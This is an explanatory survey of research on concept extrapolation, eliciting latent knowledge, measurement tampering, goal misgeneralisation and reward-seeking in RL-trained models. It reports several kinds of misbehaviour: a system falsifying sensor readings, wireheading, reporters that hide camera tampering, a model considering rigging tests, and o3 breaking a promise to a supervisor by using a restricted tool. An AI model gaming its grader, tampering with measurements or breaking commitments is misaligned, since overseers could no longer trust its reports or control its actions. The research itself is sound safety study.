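Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate the problem with the concept of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. Once surgeons learned to transplant hearts, a person whose heart had stopped could be walking soon afterwards. A police system that used the old definition would arrest the surgeons. People now generally define death by the state of the brain, and a technique for repairing brains would force them to revise the definition again.

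Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features that defined a concept stop occurring together, either because the world has changed or because the system has learned to describe it in more detail. *Value splintering* is model splintering of a concept that is part of a goal or reward. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, a system has the goal of reducing carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. If it learns to falsify the readings, lowering the readings and lowering carbon dioxide become different goals.

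Some splits are trivial, since a car in a new colour is still a car. Others leave one clear successor, as when physicists carried the concept of inertial mass over from Newton's theory to relativity. Armstrong's example of a concept with two legitimate successors is temperature. The word once covered both how hot something feels and whatever makes it so. Physicists now define temperature as the rate at which a system's energy E changes with its entropy S,

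T = dE/dS,

while the feeling of heat has become a subject for neuroscience. A metal rail and a wooden bench in the same cold room are a conflict case. They have the same physical temperature, but the metal feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. A chemist and a designer of handrails could give different answers about which object is colder, and both would be right for their purposes.

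### The proposed cycle

Aligned AI describes a system that has learned its task from data about adults and then meets a baby. Combined with Armstrong's remarks on caution, the proposal has four steps:

1. Notice that features which used to agree now disagree.
2. Generate several goals that fit the old data but conflict in the new situation.
3. Ask a person which goal is right.
4. In the meantime, act in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

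Armstrong formalizes the first step by treating a model of the world as a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. A better model has more features, and a translation connects it to the old one. For example, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The more detailed van der Waals equation gives about 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide and 25.5 for helium. One situation in the old model becomes several in the new one, and a concept defined in the old model splinters if its possible extensions disagree about them. Armstrong told Filan that this formalism can describe any such change, but that it may be too general to be useful except as an aid to thinking.

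The new data also determine which candidates are worth generating. Suppose a classifier learns from pictures of a 0 above another 0, and a 1 above another 1. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds. If the unlabelled data contain a 0 above a 1, the useful split is between upper and lower digits. If they contain digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful split is between those halves. Aligned AI contrasts this with a fully Bayesian learner, which would have to list its candidate classifiers before seeing any ambiguous picture.

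### Acting cautiously

For the last step, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate goals. Suppose a system that learned from videos of happy people can't tell whether to increase the number of happy people, h, or the number of such videos, v. It has 1,000 units of resources. Making a person happy costs 50 units and a video costs 1. If the system maximises h + v, it makes 1,000 videos and no one happy. If it maximises

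log h + log v,

it spends half its resources on each goal, whatever the prices, and produces ten happy people and 500 videos. It can't neglect either goal, because the logarithm falls without limit as h or v approaches zero.

This protects the intended goal, but leaves fewer resources for it as the number of candidates grows. If 100 candidates each require different things, the intended one would get only 1% of the resources.

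The method also fails if two candidates are exact opposites. Filan asked about someone who wants a high bank balance. The person might always want it to be high, or might want it to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low afterwards. Both candidates fit all past behaviour, but once the blockchain is long enough, anything that satisfies one goes against the other.

Armstrong agreed that cautiously mixing goals doesn't work when they are directly opposed, but would ignore a reversed goal unless some evidence pointed to it, as people do with "grue". People's other values don't suddenly reverse, and most people would say they don't want this one to. Armstrong also suggested that many odd candidates would cancel out, because each has an equally arbitrary opposite. Filan replied that averaging a goal with its exact reversal leaves the system indifferent to everything.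 Armstrong answered that this is the ordinary problem of induction.

That answer is reasonable, but it means the system needs a preference among candidates before it asks anyone a question. Armstrong accepts this, and would let programmers add a rule against unexplained reversals. Concept extrapolation therefore relies on an inductive bias that its designers partly choose by hand.

### What one answer settles

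In ordinary active learning, a model finds an input it is unsure about and asks a person to label it. The label mainly gives information about that input and others like it. Aligned AI points out that in concept extrapolation, the person's answer also gives information about the system's whole objective.

Suppose there are 10,000 unlabelled pictures with a mix rate of 10%, and the candidates are a perfect text reader and a perfect expression reader. They disagree on 1,000 pictures. If a person labels one smiling face marked SAD as 1, the system keeps the expression reader, which also determines the labels of the other 999. With more candidates, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so choosing among 20 takes at least five answers.

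If the person mislabels 5% of pictures, there is a 5% chance that the system will choose the wrong classifier and get all 1,000 conflict cases wrong, whereas an ordinary query would have a 5% chance of adding one wrong label to the data. Asking about three pictures and following the majority reduces the chance of choosing the wrong classifier to about 0.7%, provided the mistakes are independent. If the same thing misleads the person every time, more questions of the same kind won't help.

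### When the person can't judge

A person can see both the face and the word in a photograph, so the conflict case is easy to label. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case that is harder to label, an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI system controls the machinery. It has a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose videos would get a good rating.

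Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem of getting a model to report such information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers could train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

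- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports the category that contains it.
- The *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

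| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and a person can confirm it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and alters the camera undetectably | No | Yes | Yes |

Truth and human belief are completely correlated in every situation that people can check. The third situation is a conflict case, but asking one person or ten about it would select the wrong reporter, because the altered video misleads all of them.

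Mistakes in the training labels make this worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training examples, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator disagrees with 100 of them. The correlation is then incomplete, but the labels match the spurious feature wherever the two features differ.

Developers could stage thefts that fool the evaluators and label those thefts correctly. This provides real conflict cases, but only for tricks that the developers can think of and carry out. They could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues see value in independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

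The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they analyse a simplified predictor and a simplified person, each reasoning with a network of linked probabilities. The earlier experiments with Alice's opinions show that a similar confusion can occur in a real language model, although probes trained on correct labels avoided it.

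Armstrong told Filan that asking people questions is a stopgap for current systems. Possible replacements include an idealised form of human feedback, cautious mixtures, and rules based on what people want their own values to be like. Armstrong thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it. In the SmartVault example, a list with both reporters would be useful even before anyone chose between them, because a developer could reject any plan on which the reporters disagreed.

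### Measurement tampering

Researchers can test a version of this problem when they know the truth and withhold it from the method. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets for this, and Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on two of them.

In Diamond in a Vault, each example is a short program that changes a list called "vault", which starts with a diamond in it. Several measurements check whether the diamond is still there. One converts the list to text and looks for the word "Diamond". A program can tamper with this measurement by removing the diamond and redefining the conversion so that its output always contains the word. The second dataset, Generated Stories, poses the same kind of problem in stories instead of code.

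Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always accurate, and a harder, untrusted part, where they may not be. A *real positive* is an example in which all the measurements and the outcome are good. In a *fake positive*, the measurements are good only because of tampering. About 10% of the untrusted examples are fake positives.

The two competing concepts are "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are good". They always agree in the trusted data, like the smile and the word HAPPY. In the untrusted data, they disagree only when the outcome is bad but the measurements are all good, because programs tamper only to make a bad outcome look good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE's two heads to disagree in only that direction, with the first answering "bad" and the second "good".

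This asymmetry also removes the need for a person to label conflict cases. Whenever the heads disagree, the one that answers "bad" should be the one that tracks the real outcome. No such rule exists for faces and words, because a smiling face marked SAD and an unsmiling face marked HAPPY are both possible.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE and DivDis with two simple baselines and an established probe for evidence of tampering. If a program tampers with only two of three measurements, the third still shows that the diamond is missing. The probe uses such failed attempts: it learns to distinguish untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples, in the hope that it will also detect successful tampering with all three.

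The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so chance is 0.5. The tampering probe scored highest, with 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it scored below the probe but clearly above the baselines. DivDis beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

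ACE came close without using the fact that there are several measurements, which the probe depends on. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be useful against a system that never leaves traces of failed attempts, but they didn't test that case. ACE also had some advantages in this comparison. Its assumed minimum mix rate was 10%, about the true share of fake positives. Methods for this benchmark also start from a network already trained to predict the measurements, so ACE did without the untrusted measurements only when training the detector itself.

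The networks were small, with 350 million parameters for the programs and 1 billion for the stories. The untrusted examples are also harder in general, so the heads could learn to disagree about difficult examples instead of tampered ones. ACE's high score on the programs suggests that this wasn't a serious problem there. The developer of a real SmartVault couldn't calculate the score, because nobody would know which positives were fake.

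The asymmetry holds in these datasets but can fail elsewhere. For example, a dirty lens could hide a diamond that is still in the vault, and the head that answers "bad" would then be wrong. Armstrong hopes for a similar rule against *wireheading*, where a system takes control of how its own reward is measured. The rule would use the fact that wireheading requires affecting only a small part of the world, while the intended goal concerns a much larger part. In the interview, Armstrong gave a 40% chance that a sufficiently clear formula of this kind exists.

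### Is this more than robustness to unfamiliar data?

A reader of Aligned AI's announcement objected that its definition of concept extrapolation sounds like *robustness to distributional change*, the older problem of making a system work on data unlike its training data. Researchers working on that problem had already considered systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for supervision. Franklin and colleagues largely accept the connection and describe model splintering as a variation of the same problem.

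Concept extrapolation and research on robustness differ over when a system should ask for clarification. A photograph of a smiling face marked HAPPY under purple light may be unlike anything in the training data, but the system doesn't need to ask about it if both candidates give the same answer. A detector of unusual inputs might miss a smiling face marked SAD because both parts are familiar, even though the candidates disagree completely. Research on robustness also usually assumes that the correct answer exists and the model has failed to find it, whereas people had to decide how to extend concepts such as death and temperature.

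For image classifiers, concept extrapolation differs little in practice from DivDis, which also generates candidates and asks for a few labels, and which Lee and colleagues developed without the theory of splintering. Concept extrapolation's more distinctive claim is that the same approach could extend human values to situations that nobody has yet considered. Armstrong sees the image experiments as a way to develop a theory, and would not apply the same training method to a dangerous system. Filan worried that such a system could raise problems that never appear with images, and the classifier results do little to address that concern.

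### Do human concepts have natural boundaries?

ACE assumes that the boundaries of human concepts lie in regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues base this assumption on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that the world has natural divisions that people and learning systems both tend to find.

One reason for doubt, according to Franklin and colleagues, is that human concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features rather than anything fundamental. A concept then has a clear boundary only if few things have some of its features without the others. Armstrong makes a similar point about human rights, which are relatively easy to extend because the division between humans and other animals is fairly clear. The division would be less clear if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, and it is already less clear for embryos, which leads to disputes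 about their rights.

The assumption can therefore hold for a concept at first and fail later. If new technology produced every intermediate state between a living brain and a dead one, there would no longer be a gap between them. The data would then no longer show where the boundary should be, and people would have to choose it.

### What if no candidate is right?

If the list contains only a text reader and an expression reader, a person can choose only between those two, even if the intended concept is neither. A system can detect some of these cases by asking about both kinds of conflict. If the person assigns label 1 to both, neither reader is right.

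Daniels and colleagues suggest that the candidates could still serve as a "basis" for constructing the intended concept. In this example, a picture gets label 1 if either classifier outputs 1, so the system can combine the two classifiers without further training. This approach requires more questions. With two binary features, two answers determine the label of every combination missing from the training data. With ten features, it would take 1,022 answers, unless the system assumes that simpler combinations are more likely.

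A basis can't supply a feature that none of the candidates uses. If the designer wanted to detect genuine happiness and some of the smiles are posed, no combination of the text reader and the expression reader will separate genuine smiles from posed ones. Questions about smiling faces marked SAD might not reveal the problem, because if all the smiles in those pictures are genuine, the person's answers will always match the expression reader's.

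## What happens when the undecided concept is an agent's goal?

In *reinforcement learning*, training data can leave an agent's goal undecided, just as it can leave the meaning of a label undecided. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

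An agent's actions determine much of what it sees in training, whereas a classifier trains on whatever pictures the designer supplies. Suppose a game rewards reaching a coin, which is usually at the right-hand end of a level but occasionally in a side passage. An agent that always runs right sometimes finds nothing at the end, but it never enters the passage, so it never collects the reward that would show that the coin counts there too. The agent therefore gets only part of the evidence that the conflict cases in its training levels could provide.

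Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. It can lose its abilities, for example by getting stuck, or it can keep them and competently pursue something other than the intended goal, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. To make the distinction precise, they compare how probable an agent's path is if it is heading for some goal and if it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times more probable if the agent was heading for a goal, while the path of an agent that got stuck was more probable if it was following a fixed rule. This calculation is impractical in large environments, so their main experiments rely on observing behaviour.

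### The coin and the right-hand end

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" were completely correlated. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

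Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but instead trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level. That agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

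The CoinRun agent's wrong goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to go right, since both fit the results. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, which is strong evidence that the wall wasn't its goal.

The agent also had a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had thus learned different wrong goals from the same rewards, and correcting one might not correct the other.

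### Which goal does the agent pick up?

In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem after training, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It favoured colour over shape, like the networks trained on DSprites.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with a single goal and others with two goals in succession. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairs, many of them new to it. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent reached more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. This is the same kind of rule as feature strength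 in language models. Training did not reward the agents for such consistent preferences.

An agent's first goal still influenced its choices after training on a second goal. When the first goal was a red cross and the second a red ring, the agent's preference for red became stronger, and it learned less about rings than it would have without the shared colour. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably, so a developer can't predict an agent's goal from its last stage of training alone.

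### ACE on CoinRun

Training on a few randomised levels corrects the CoinRun agent's behaviour because the agent receives a reward for reaching the coin in its new position. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without that reward by using ACE, which trains classifiers to disagree on some unlabelled examples.

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which showed it which situations brought a reward.
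2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the two sets of recordings and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using ACE's estimate of the coin reward instead of a real one.

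A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two candidates instead of having the person choose between them. The researchers tested every agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

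The random mover shows how often an agent collects the coin by accident. Standard training beat it by 3.6 percentage points, and ACE beat it by 16.2. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement, which is true of the margin over the random mover but not of the success rate. ACE failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on the same levels, which would show how many of those failures come from the wrong goal and how many from the difficulty of the game.

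The ACE agent also practised on the new kind of level, which the standard agent did not, so some of its advantage could come from familiarity. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same extra practice with the "go to the right" reward. If that agent got the coin as often as the ACE agent, the result would be weak evidence about the agents' goals. But recordings of the agents make this unlikely. In one level, both agents jumped past the coin, and the ACE agent turned back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

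The paper does not explain how ACE told the two goals apart. It describes the algorithm as proprietary and omits the loss and the assumed mix rate. The exploration could also have influenced the result. The two kinds of conflict case are a coin that is not at the end and an end without a coin, and fifty steps to the right may often show the first without reaching the second. Further tests could check whether ACE finds the same two candidates after a different kind of exploration, or in a game where more than two features of the scene predict the reward.

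Even a capable agent can't learn whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end by trying both, because neither gives a reward in the new levels.

### Choosing training levels by regret

If rewards are available in conflict cases but those cases are rare, a training method can look for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own. If V(π, θ) is the average return (total reward, with later rewards counting for less) of policy π in level θ, then

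regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere, averages 0.99, which is acceptable if training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average. But in the other 1% of levels, it gets 0 when it could have gotten 1, so its regret is 1. *Minimax-regret training* aims to select the policy whose worst regret is smallest, and by that standard the corner-seeking mouse is about as far from acceptable as it could be.

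Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. Maximising average return permits the wrong goal if the share of conflict levels is no larger than the training tolerance, which is the same threshold as for the near-optimal set of Lee and colleagues. But a policy within a small ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the available levels. The first result shows only that the wrong goal is possible, because the proof does not model which goal an agent tends to learn.

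Group DRO also concentrates on the worst case, but someone has to define the groups, whereas minimax-regret training searches for difficult levels itself. It looks for high regret instead of low return because unsolvable levels have low return but zero regret, so a search for low return would keep selecting them.

In practice, training can only approximate the worst case. One method in the study stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels. The study compared these with ordinary random sampling in three mazes. In the maze where cheese is usually in the corner, random sampling produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were conflict cases, while all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three mazes at every non-zero share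 of conflict cases tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result in each level. When that was unknown, the methods used the best result the agent had achieved there. This estimate failed in a maze where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In the conflict levels, keys were plentiful and chests scarce, and an agent that kept collecting keys was unlikely to discover a much better result by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

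If no level breaks the correlation, replaying levels can't help. ACCEL could still learn the right goal, but only if its changes could create levels that break it. A policy that had low regret across the available levels but pursued the wrong goal in one of them would be evidence against the approach, though the theorem rules this out except for small losses. The more realistic danger is that the reward is wrong, since the approach assumes it is correct in the levels that break the correlation.

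### Pleasing the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores its responses, for example by running tests on the model's code. The goals "do what the user wants" and "get a high score from the grader" lead to the same response whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

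Reward-seeking differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designer did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A game-playing agent that learned to spin a boat in circles was hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that considers rigging a test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended.

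More conflict cases helped in CoinRun because the agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin. Here the reward comes from the grader, so more conflict cases can favour a model that pleases the grader, as labelling mistakes favoured the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Minimax-regret training wouldn't correct this either if it calculates regret from the grader's scores, because a model that pleases the grader perfectly would have no regret in any situation.

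### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

One could tell a model that the grader prefers one thing and the user another, and see which it follows, but some models treat such prompts as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present a false statement as fact. The documents described what each party preferred but never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't just copy the behavior it read about.

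The first experiments used choices of programming style in which neither option is correct, such as double or single quotation marks. Documents about one party's preference were not enough. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model with opposite beliefs about two parties. In one copy, the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other copy, these preferences are reversed. The measure is

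grader gap = (share of f when the grader prefers f) − (share of f when the developer prefers f).

If the copies use double quotation marks in 80% and 50% of their programs, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. That is about 1.4 nats in log-odds, the unit used for the contests between text features.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and the other parties tended to grow during training. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

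In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
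|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 nats |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 nats |

The late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. It broke its promise much less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty, but none of the documents made it break its promise much more often than it had before reading any. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI, describes a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

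### What else could explain the gap?

The documents about the grader might simply have been more persuasive. To check this, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please, so the documents don't always tilt the result towards the grader. The test also responded to reward hacking, as the gap it measured on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards.

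Later versions of o3 might also have been better at absorbing documents in general, but then the gaps between the other parties should have grown too. Another explanation is harder to rule out: training might have taught o3 more about graders, which made documents about them easier to recall during a task. If later versions recalled the grader's preferences more often, but were no more likely to act on them once recalled, that would be evidence against growing reward-seeking.

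A contributor to *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests that o3 tries to "solve the task" in some kinds of coding and would not pursue reward everywhere. The honesty test counts against the simplest version of this idea, because a model that only wanted to complete tasks would have broken its promise equally often whatever the grader rewarded. But nearly all the evidence comes from coding and similar tasks, so the behaviour could still be limited to them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are at least about as plausible. The difference in how often the model broke its promise doesn't show whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to avoid modification.

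Reinforcement learning may not increase reward-seeking in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the increase in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the claim that any such training produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, because the two models and their training differ in many ways.

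### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Training might select for reward-seeking because it is useful in so many tasks. Most arguments about such training pressures have so far been qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test these arguments.

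The hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier, simplified mathematical model. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 training episodes. If they all take place in one environment, the model being trained can practise a trick that works only there in up to 10,000 episodes. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 environments, it can practise each such trick in at most 100. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so the model can still practise that in all 10,000.

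The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. Let p be the share of responses in which the model reasons about reward, and let A be the average extra reward that this reasoning brings. In its simplest form, the equation is

d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = A.

If A stays at 0.1, reward-seeking takes about 46 units of time to grow from 1% to 50% of responses, and about 92 units if it starts at 0.01%. If local tricks catch up first, A falls to zero and the growth stops. Varied training slows the local tricks, so even a rare general strategy has time to take over. In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when its starting share was lower.

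These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that such reasoning has a downside. If it works only by drawing on local skills, training might improve those skills instead. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments without being reward-seeking. The same is true of "do what the user wants", so training on varied environments doesn't by itself explain why a model would learn to please the grader rather than the user.

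An experiment could separate these influences by training copies of one model with the same amount of compute, on few or many environments and with accurate or flawed graders. If the grader gap were no larger after training on many environments, that would count against the hypothesis. If the gap grew with more environments only when the graders were flawed, the cause would at least partly be the conflict cases, where pleasing the grader earns more reward than doing what the user wants.
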